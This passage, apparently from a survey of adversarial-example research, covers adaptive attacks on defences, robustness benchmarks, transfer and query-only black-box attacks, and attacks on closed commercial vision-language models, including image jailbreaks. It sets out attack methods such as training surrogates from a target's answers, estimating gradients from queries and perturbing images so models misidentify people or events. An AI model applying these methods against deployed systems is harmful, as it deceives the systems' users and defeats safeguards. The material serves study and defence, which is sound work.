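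Some of these problems were visible in the original results. Adversarial examples made on another network had reduced the accuracy of the combined thermometer defence to 67%, while direct attacks left it at 80%. This is the sign of a hidden gradient that Carlini and Wagner's transfer test looks for. Athalye and colleagues list three other warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
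- an attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images, although it could simply replace them;
- random guessing within the limit finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses.

The paper also accepts that a defender might keep a model's weights secret in some settings. But it says a convincing claim of robustness should at least hold against an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. A defence that works only while the model's architecture is unknown would not meet this standard.

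### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it adaptively. To check how well they did this, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and got past all of them. The result shows that an inventor's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works, even when the inventor is trying to test it properly. The thirteen were chosen as good teaching examples, so we can't infer from them what share of all defences would fail.

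No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to each defence.

AI agents have since begun to automate some of this work. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2025, tests whether agents can break defences without human help. The main agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. With another model, the figures were 54% and 21%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working with real research code. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. Testers and attackers may therefore come to need much less expert time to break a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences for language models also fail when the attacker adapts to them.

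### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2019, Carlini and several co-authors published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines based on lessons from the earlier re-tests. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), their checklist includes adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged, meaning that running it longer doesn't lower the accuracy any further. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network kept falling as PGD took more steps, so a test with too few steps would have overstated its robustness.

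A careful adaptive attack takes time and skill, and two groups that each design their own can't easily compare results. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, offers a common minimum. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- a targeted version of the same attack that uses Croce and Hein's rescaled gap between logits;
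- a targeted attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradient.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images and another on 350, with 200 in common. Together they fool it on 550, so robust accuracy is at most 45%, although neither attack alone brings it below 60%. Square Attack provides a check for obfuscated gradients, because a defence can't stop it by hiding its gradients.

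RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness, and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These three conditions match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. According to the RobustBench instructions, defences that violate these conditions often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Defences that come with a proof of robustness are exempt.

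The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by its lowest measured robust accuracy. This has already changed the order at the top. One entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 75.28% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the original network. An attack using BPDA then lowered it to 73.10%, which erased the apparent improvement.

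### When an attack has the wrong objective

AutoAttack's estimate of robustness can be much less accurate when a defence changes what counts as a mistake. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied defences that give every real class a "dummy" twin, so a network for ten classes has 20 logits. During training, the network learns to assign clean images to the real class and adversarial examples to that class's dummy. If a dummy has the highest logit, the defence reports the corresponding real class, so the final answer is still correct.

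An ordinary untargeted attack tries to make any other logit exceed that of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4.0, its dummy 3.5, and the best wrong class 2.5. The easiest way for the attack to succeed is to raise the dummy's logit. If it reaches logits of 3.0, 5.0 and 2.6, it has succeeded by its own measure, because 5.0 is greater than 3.0. But the defence converts the dummy back to the correct class, so the image is still classified correctly.

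A useful attack has to beat both, so its objective should be

max(correct class, its dummy) − (highest logit among all the rest)

and it succeeds when this is negative. In the example, the value has gone from 1.5 to 2.4, which means that the ordinary attack has moved the image further from a real mistake. DAWA attacks the correct class and its dummy together, and gives more weight to whichever has the higher logit.

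Yu and colleagues tested the attack on a dummy-class network that classified 88.81% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The L-infinity limit was 8/255.

| Attack | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 73.03% |
| PGD | 100 | 62.71% |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 58.61% |
| DAWA | 100 | 32.01% |
| DAWA, with added targeted attacks | 1,000 | 29.52% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack overestimated robustness the most, by more than 40 percentage points. DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps, so the problem was not a lack of computation. Two other dummy-class networks also did worse under DAWA than under AutoAttack, by about 10 and 26 points.

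The untargeted objective causes this problem. Carlini and Wagner's original loss requires the logit of a chosen target class to exceed every other logit, which would include that of the correct class's dummy. A targeted attack with that loss should therefore avoid the problem. A tester still has to know how the defence turns logits into an answer, because a standard attack can't determine this automatically.

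### What has survived

Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up under adaptive attacks. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a problem with two parts:

minimise over weights θ: the average of [ max over permitted changes δ of loss(x + δ; θ) ]

The inner part of adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. The gradient stays usable because training depends on it, as an attack does. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed, or the much weaker robustness claimed for a related method, cascade adversarial training.

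Robust accuracy has improved since then, though slowly. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 47% |
| RobustBench's top entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The top entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Its figure comes from AutoAttack alone. The figure is probably about right because the network contains no unusual components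 that might obstruct the attack, but an adaptive attack could still lower it.

Even the best of these models misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues note that ordinary networks classify nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust networks also lose some accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies this loss, uses 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and 30 for ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is only 4/255.

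Adversarial training also takes a great deal of data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million extra generated images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a smaller version of their model trained only on real images reached 56.85% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 77.16% accuracy on unaltered images. When 90% of the training images were generated, these figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%.

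Their method runs a ten-step attack in every training step. Their largest model trained for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, which took about 43 hours if an epoch covers 50,000 images. An ordinary network can train on the same dataset on a single machine.

A network trained against L-infinity changes also has only limited robustness to changes measured by other norms, as Athalye and colleagues observe. There has been progress on small benchmarks, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the robustness of vision in commercial AI models as still largely unsolved.

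Certified defences avoid the weakness of attack-based testing by proving that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. These proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Reluplex can provide such proofs, but only for very small networks.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, works with much larger ones. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, no change with an L2 size below

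σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. This is about the average distortion that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to reach a random class on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee only to 0.58. More noise would extend it further but would also make the images harder to classify. Estimating p requires running the model many times on each image, and because the estimate comes from a sample, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows, so publishing the architecture and weights would not weaken it.

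## Adversarial examples that transfer to an unknown model

Premise 1 is that an attacker needs the gradient of the target's own loss. The transfer test on distilled networks already contradicted it, but the surrogate in that test had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the weights can still take three steps:

1. Obtain or train a surrogate model for the same task.
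2. Make adversarial examples on the surrogate, using its gradient.
3. Submit them to the target.

What matters is how often the examples transfer, and how much larger the changes have to be.

### What an imperfect surrogate costs

The linear model from earlier has 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.02 or −0.02, and a margin of 1.0. An attacker who has the weights reaches the boundary by moving every input by 0.05. Suppose the attacker only has a surrogate, whose weights have the same sign as the target's on a share q of the inputs. A step of size e lowers the margin by 0.02e for each input where the signs agree and raises it by 0.02e for each of the others. The total reduction is

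1000 × 0.02e × (q − (1 − q)) = 20e(2q − 1)

so the attacker reaches the boundary at

e = 0.05 / (2q − 1)

| Share of signs that agree (q) | Step needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | no finite step |

An attacker who doesn't know the weights needs more distortion, and the amount grows quickly as q falls. At q = 0.5 the surrogate is no better than tossing a coin. The attack is already hopeless at 0.525, where the attacker would have to change every input by 1, its whole range. The minimum q depends on the distortion limit. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 needs q to be at least 0.75.

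The attacker usually can't measure q, so has to guess how far past the surrogate's boundary to move the example. Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack is one way to move it further.

### Evidence from small networks

Szegedy and colleagues measured this effect in the paper that introduced the L-BFGS attack. They trained three small fully connected networks on MNIST. Networks A and B had different layer sizes but learned from the same half of the training images. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half.

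Network B misclassified 26.2% of the adversarial examples made on network A, and network C misclassified only 5.9%. These examples had an average change of about 0.06 per pixel. Enlarging the same changes to 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

In this experiment, sharing training data with the target mattered more than sharing its architecture. The enlarged examples made on C fooled B 50% of the time, although B had different layer sizes. They fooled A, which had the same layer sizes as C, only 27% of the time. Three tiny networks can't establish a general rule, but nothing in these results suggests that an attacker has to match the target's layers.

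### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

An attacker may not have labelled data to train a surrogate on. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes how to get the labels from the target, even if it returns only the predicted class:

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
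3. Ask the target to label the inputs, and train the surrogate on its answers.
4. Make a new input from each old one by moving every pixel by a fixed amount λ, in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the class the target chose.
5. Add the new inputs to the old ones and return to step 3.

The fourth step picks inputs where the surrogate's output changes quickly, since these are the most informative about where the target's boundaries lie. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. The set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) limited this growth by sampling.

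The researchers attacked models that three companies had trained and hosted. A neural network at MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples. With 800 queries and logistic regression surrogates, which are simple linear classifiers, they fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. The type, number and size of the surrogate's layers had relatively little effect on success, so an attacker who guesses the architecture wrong can still succeed nearly as often, at least on tasks this simple.

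These were real services, but the models were not the companies' own products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers were meant to train Google's service on their own data. The researchers had supplied the training data, from small datasets such as MNIST, so they knew each model's task unusually well even though they didn't know what kind of model the company had built.

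Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between five kinds of model on MNIST. Logistic regression was a very good surrogate for some of them: a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree 87.42%. Neural networks were the hardest targets. They misclassified 38.27% of examples made on a neural network, but only 0.82% to about 12% of those made on other kinds of model. The lowest figures may partly reflect weak attacks, since the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the rest. At least 49% of examples transferred between neural networks trained on separate parts of the data, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

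### Targeted attacks and several surrogates at once

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues carried out the first large study of transfer on ImageNet. They made adversarial examples on each of five convolutional networks and tested them on the other four. Changes of less than 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly. When the typical change was about 23 levels, which is very large, untargeted examples fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

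Three of the five networks were ResNets, which differ mainly in depth. An unrelated network was sometimes about as good a surrogate for a ResNet as another ResNet was. Examples made on one ResNet fooled another 77% to 87% of the time. Those made on VGG-16 fooled the ResNets about as often (78% to 83%), but those made on GoogLeNet did so less often (61% to 66%).

Targeted examples almost never transferred. The surrogate always classified them as the chosen class, but another network did so at most 4% of the time, and making the perturbation larger didn't help.

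Liu and colleagues then attacked four networks at once and tested the result on the fifth. For a target class t, their objective is to minimise

−log(α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + α₃p₃(t) + α₄p₄(t))

where pᵢ(t) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target class, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The targeted examples now reached their class on the unseen network 11% to 46% of the time, although the typical change rose to about 30 levels. Untargeted examples fooled it at least 94% of the time, with a smaller change of about 17 levels.

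The linear model shows why several surrogates can be better than one. Suppose each surrogate has the right sign on 75% of inputs, and their errors are independent. If the attacker follows the majority of three surrogates, about 84% of the signs are correct, and the step needed falls from 0.10 to 0.073. With five surrogates, it falls to 0.063. Extra surrogates don't help if they all make the same errors.

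Similarity between the surrogates and the unseen network had a clearer effect on these targeted attacks. When the unseen network was a ResNet, the four surrogates included the other two ResNets, and the success rate was between 38% and 46%. It was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, neither of which was closely related to any of the surrogates.

Liu and colleagues also submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without querying it to build a surrogate. They knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Clarifai gave 76% of the targeted examples made on four networks labels unrelated to the real content, and gave 18% labels close to the intended class. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye, and each percentage is based on 100 images.

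### Why adversarial examples transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to linearity. If networks behave almost linearly and learn similar functions from similar data, their gradients should point in similar directions, so changing an input along one network's gradient should also work against many others.

Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring the angles between the gradients of their five networks. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and in the linear example it equals 2q − 1. They found cosines close to 0, so the gradients were almost perpendicular, and concluded that the explanation doesn't hold for ImageNet networks.

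A small cosine may still be enough for an attack to transfer. In a linear model, the L2 change that an attacker needs is the smallest possible change divided by the cosine. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 with an average L2 change of 0.32, or about 0.16 levels per pixel value. Liu and colleagues used changes more than 100 times as large, so a cosine of 0.01 could have been enough. This calculation is rough, because the networks were different and a network is far from linear over changes that large. It suggests that transfer between models with almost perpendicular gradients depends on allowing large distortions.

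A larger limit also gives the attacker more directions to choose from. In a linear model, an attacker whose L2 limit is m times the smallest change that works has about m² perpendicular directions that all reach the boundary, or about 25 at five times the minimum. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used this relationship to count such directions on real networks. They allowed an L2 change of 5 on MNIST, nearly three times what the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on average to reach a random class.

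*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found about 44 adversarial directions per digit on one fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. The paper's abstract gives only this result. On a pair of convolutional networks, it found about 15 directions, of which an average of only 2.24 transferred. The shared region of adversarial examples therefore seems to be much larger for some kinds of network than for others. *PubDef* (2023) used many public models to make 264 adversarial examples for each image and checked whether they shared a low-dimensional region. It found some evidence that they did when the source models were robustly trained.

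Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two networks' boundaries lie. Moving from an MNIST digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was typically only 0.32 away from the first. An attacker who uses the first network as a surrogate and goes about 20% further than needed to fool it will often fool the second too. When the second network had an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, or about 38% of the distance to the first boundary.

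One of their attacks uses no gradient, not even a surrogate's. It averages the images in each class and moves a digit along the difference between the two averages. When the task was telling 3s from 7s, an L2 change of 4 reduced a fully connected network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The attack is crude, and the other digit is faintly visible in some of the images. But an attacker can compute it from data alone, and it works because every accurate model of the task has to respond to the difference between the classes.

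Shared features may be one reason adversarial examples transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the argument that models which rely on the same weak features will all fail when an attacker disturbs them. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) also lists similar learned knowledge among the causes of transfer.

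Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case where the features differ. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't compute a product, so it went on using the digit's shape. Each model still had adversarial examples close to its inputs, but they no longer transferred. An attack had to change both the shape and the two pixels to fool both models. So a model can resist adversarial examples made on one surrogate without being robust, though an attacker who has surrogates of both kinds can combine the changes.

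The surrogate's smoothness may matter too. If its output has many small irregularities, its gradient may lead to a weakness that no other model has. Liu and colleagues found a small hole in the region where VGG-16 classified an image correctly. An adversarial example in that hole would fool VGG-16 but none of the other networks. Smoothness could also explain why simple surrogates like logistic regression worked so well against Amazon and Google, although those companies' models may have been simple as well.

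These explanations are compatible. In all of them, the target's architecture can affect transfer only indirectly, by changing which features the model learns or where its decision boundaries lie.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most early tests compared convolutional networks with each other. Vision transformers are a harder test. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared them with two groups of convolutional networks, Big Transfer models and ResNets. Of these two groups, only the Big Transfer models were first trained on a very large collection of images, as the transformers were.

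For each pair of models, the researchers ran three attacks on images that both models classified correctly and kept the best result. The table shows how often the examples transferred on CIFAR-10, with one model from each group and an L-infinity limit of 0.031, or about 8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. Where the surrogate and target are listed as the same model, the surrogate is a separately trained copy.

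| Surrogate | Target: transformer (ViT-L-16) | Target: Big Transfer (BiT-M-R101x3) | Target: ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT-L-16) | 89.6% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Big Transfer (BiT-M-R101x3) | 13.7% | 100.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 85.7% |

This is the best evidence so far for hiding an architecture. An attacker who guessed the right architecture would succeed at least 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 45% for one who guessed wrong.

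But the groups differ in more than architecture. Big Transfer models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet few examples transferred between them on CIFAR-10. Their training differed, which may explain much of the low transfer. On ImageNet, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a Big Transfer model 55.3% of the time, about twice as often as examples made on a larger Big Transfer model (28.0%). Image size also mattered. Between two versions of the same transformer, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for 512, examples transferred only 64.5% of the time in one direction and 43.4% in the other. The comparison between transformers and Big Transfer models is a better test of whether architecture matters, because both were first trained on a very large collection of images.

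The direction of transfer also matters. In the table, examples made on the transformer fooled the Big Transfer model about three times as often as examples made on Big Transfer fooled the transformer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports the same asymmetry between transformers and convolutional networks, and suggests it arises because transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns. An attacker who doesn't know which type of network the target is would therefore do better to make the examples on a transformer.

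Two models can have adversarial examples in common even when examples made against one rarely fool the other. Mahmood and colleagues tested a defence that holds a transformer and a Big Transfer model and picks one at random for each image. Using the weights of both models, they attacked it by following a weighted sum of the two gradients, which succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet. An example that fools only one of the models works half the time, so a success rate of 74% implies that at least about half the images fooled both.

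The same pair was much more robust against an attacker without the weights. The attacker labelled all the CIFAR-10 training data by querying the defence, then trained a transformer on those labels. Robust accuracy was 57%, 26.2 percentage points higher than for a single model. Combining secrecy with variety therefore helped, but the attacker used only one surrogate. An attacker who suspected a mixed defence could train a surrogate of each kind and add up their gradients, as Liu and colleagues did with four networks.

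Better attacks have since narrowed the gap between families. The attack in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) ignores the part of the gradient that passes through a transformer's attention units, and changes only some of the patches at each step, so that it doesn't fit the surrogate too closely. In tests on eight transformers and seven convolutional networks, these changes greatly improved transfer, including across very different architectures. The low transfer that Mahmood and colleagues measured was therefore probably due in part to the attacks they used.

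### Closed commercial models

Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the architectures and weights of their main models secret, so attacks on them show whether secrecy protects a model in practice. The models accept an image along with a written question. Many vision-language models first use an image encoder to turn the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can use a public encoder as the surrogate, most commonly CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

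Zhang and colleagues tested how little skill such an attack takes. They started with a source image, chose a target image or phrase, and used ordinary PGD to look for the image x that maximises

Σ similarity( fᵢ(x), fᵢ(target) ), with every pixel of x within ε of the source

where the fᵢ are several public CLIP encoders and similarity is the cosine between two embeddings. They ran 15,000 steps with ε = 8/255 and made random alterations to the image during the search, a standard way to improve transfer. They had no access to the commercial models except as ordinary users.

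In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-known historical events to match the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. In another, they took photographs of ten famous people and altered each to match each of the other nine, then asked who was in the picture.

| Model | Called the event fake | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
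|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | refuses to name people | refuses to name people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | refuses to name people | refuses to name people |

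The paper's text describes every model except Claude as fooled in most cases, but the rate it reports for Qwen is just under half. As with Liu and colleagues' classifiers, keeping the models from giving the right answer was much easier than making them give a particular wrong one.

The attack again needed large distortions. With ε = 4/255, it almost never made a model name the chosen person, and with 16/255 it succeeded much more often. Carlini and Wagner, who had the weights of Inception v3, needed a distortion of only about 1.5/255 on average to make it output a random class. Images with prominent text were even harder to attack, probably because the models read text well. An attack on an image of medicine packaging needed ε = 32/255, and the models still often mentioned the original text. The changes are sometimes visible even at 8/255.

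Zhang and colleagues also found evidence for shared features. When they adjusted random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared, along with fragments of the words. Grok then used this image to generate a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The attack seems to add traces of the target concept, which any model with a similar enough encoder will detect.

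A larger comparison shows how much success depends on the attack. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of 1,000 pairs of images, the attack had to make the model describe one image as if it were the other. Seven of the eight attacks used the same five surrogates and a limit of 16/255. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the descriptions and counted a success when their similarity was at least 0.5.

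The average success rate ranged from 0.1% for the weakest attack to 75.0% for the researchers' own. The two weakest attacks both stayed below 1%, so testing with only those could have suggested that secrecy protected these models. The researchers' attack matches both the whole images and small regions of them, and varies the brightness and colour during the search. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, its success rate fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the regional matching, and to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour.

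In August 2026 the researchers tried the three strongest attacks on five newer models.

| Model | Best attack | Better of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

The GPT-5.6 models resisted the older attacks fairly well but lost much of this advantage against the new one. Processing the image before giving it to the model provided only partial protection in the test on 100 pairs. JPEG compression lowered the best attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six such defences lowered it to 58.7%. The attacks had not been adapted to these defences, and attacks adapted to them would probably succeed more often.

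Closed models are still harder to attack than open ones. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 86.3% of the time on six open models and 75.0% on six closed ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a larger gap between surrogate and target, so it combines several surrogates with random changes to the image when attacking commercial models.

### Attacks that do not transfer

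A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers can optimise an image to jailbreak a model whose weights they have, but such images transfer to other models far less well than images that make a model misperceive what they show.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised jailbreak images on single models and on groups of models. The images worked on the models used to make them but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Knowing that part of the architecture would therefore not have helped the attacker.

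Some images did transfer between models that had the same pretraining and starting weights but slightly different training data, and between versions of one model saved at different points in its training. Attacking a larger group of models that closely resembled the target also improved transfer considerably.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why text attacks transfer between vision-language models more readily than image attacks. Words are a language model's ordinary input, and every language model has to interpret them in much the same way. An image reaches the language model as a change to its internal numbers, which each model arranges differently, so a change that works on one model has little effect on another. The paper tested 16 vision-language models and found that jailbreaks written as text transferred, sometimes succeeding on every attempt. They seemed to transfer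 best between models built on the same family of language model.

This seems to conflict with the attacks on commercial models, which also used images. Zhang and colleagues argue that their images change only how the model represents what it is shown, and different encoders represent images in similar ways. A jailbreak also has to change how the language model behaves, and a public image encoder contains no information about that behavior.

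Keeping the weights private therefore seems to protect a model from image jailbreaks made on unrelated surrogates. The protection would be weaker for a company that publishes one version of a model and keeps a later one secret, because some of these images did transfer between models as closely related as those two versions.

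## Attacks that use only the model's answers

A surrogate attack needs a gradient from another model. An attacker who can query the target doesn't need that other model. Score-based attacks use the probabilities the target returns for each class, and label-only attacks use only the predicted class.

### Measuring a gradient from outside

An attacker can measure the gradient by changing the input values one at a time. Let f(x) be a loss that the attacker can compute from the model's output, and let eᵢ be an input with 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. For a small step h,

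f(x + heᵢ) ≈ f(x) + h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ

f(x − heᵢ) ≈ f(x) − h·gᵢ + ½h²·cᵢ

where gᵢ is the slope the attacker wants and cᵢ is the curvature. Subtracting the second line from the first removes both f(x) and the curvature, which leaves

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

The small network used earlier to explain backpropagation had a score of 3 and a gradient of (6, −3) at x = (1, 1). An attacker who sees only the score can set x₁ to 1.01 and then 0.99, which gives scores of 3.06 and 2.94. Dividing the difference, 0.12, by 0.02 gives a slope of 6. The same test on x₂ gives 2.97 and 3.03, so its slope is −3. The attacker has found the whole gradient with four queries, without knowing the architecture or the weights. Premise 2 is therefore true only of an attacker who has to calculate the gradient from the network's architecture and weights.

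The drawback is the number of queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. For Inception v3, which has 268,203 input values, one gradient takes 536,406. An attack that runs 10,000 steps on the smaller image would need about 61 million queries.

### ZOO

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to run the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack without access to the network's internals. It calculates the gap between logits from the logarithms of the probabilities. To save queries, it measures the slopes for only 128 randomly chosen input values at each step and changes only those, which takes 256 queries.

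On CIFAR-10, ZOO reached its target class 96.8% of the time with an average L2 distortion of 0.40. The white-box attack always succeeded, with a distortion of 0.38. The researchers also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a surrogate with the same architecture as the target, and only 5.3% of those examples reached the target class. The surrogate's training started from only 150 images, so a better surrogate would probably succeed more often. Still, querying the target helped far more in this test than knowing its architecture. But ZOO's settings allowed up to about 2.3 million queries per image.

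Against Inception v3, ZOO searches for a pattern of changes only 32 pixels wide and enlarges it to cover the image. In an untargeted attack, it fooled the network on 88.9% of images. It used at most about 384,000 queries per image, fewer than it would need to estimate one full gradient. The average distortion was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack.

### Random directions

An attacker can use even fewer queries by changing every input value at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes an attack that picks a random direction u, uses two queries to measure the slope along it, and multiplies u by that slope. The attack averages the results over many directions to estimate the gradient.

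In the two-input example, the slope is 3 along (1, 1) and 9 along (1, −1). The average of 3 × (1, 1) and 9 × (1, −1) is (6, −3), the correct gradient. The first direction alone would give (3, 3), which has the wrong sign for x₂. An attacker who tries far fewer directions than there are pixels gets only a rough estimate, but PGD can use it because the estimate's errors tend to cancel over many steps.

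The researchers tested targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every class's probability | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returned the probabilities of all classes, a complete attack typically took about 1/46 as many queries as estimating a single gradient pixel by pixel. If the model returns only the top class, the attacker has to create a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still gives the target class.

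The paper also reports a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. The attackers didn't have a list of the possible labels.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did away with the gradient altogether. Their L-infinity attack works by trial and error:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, with each stripe's colour values raised or lowered by the full limit ε.
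2. Pick a square at a random position, and set the change in each colour channel to either +ε or −ε across the whole square.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model gives a wrong answer.

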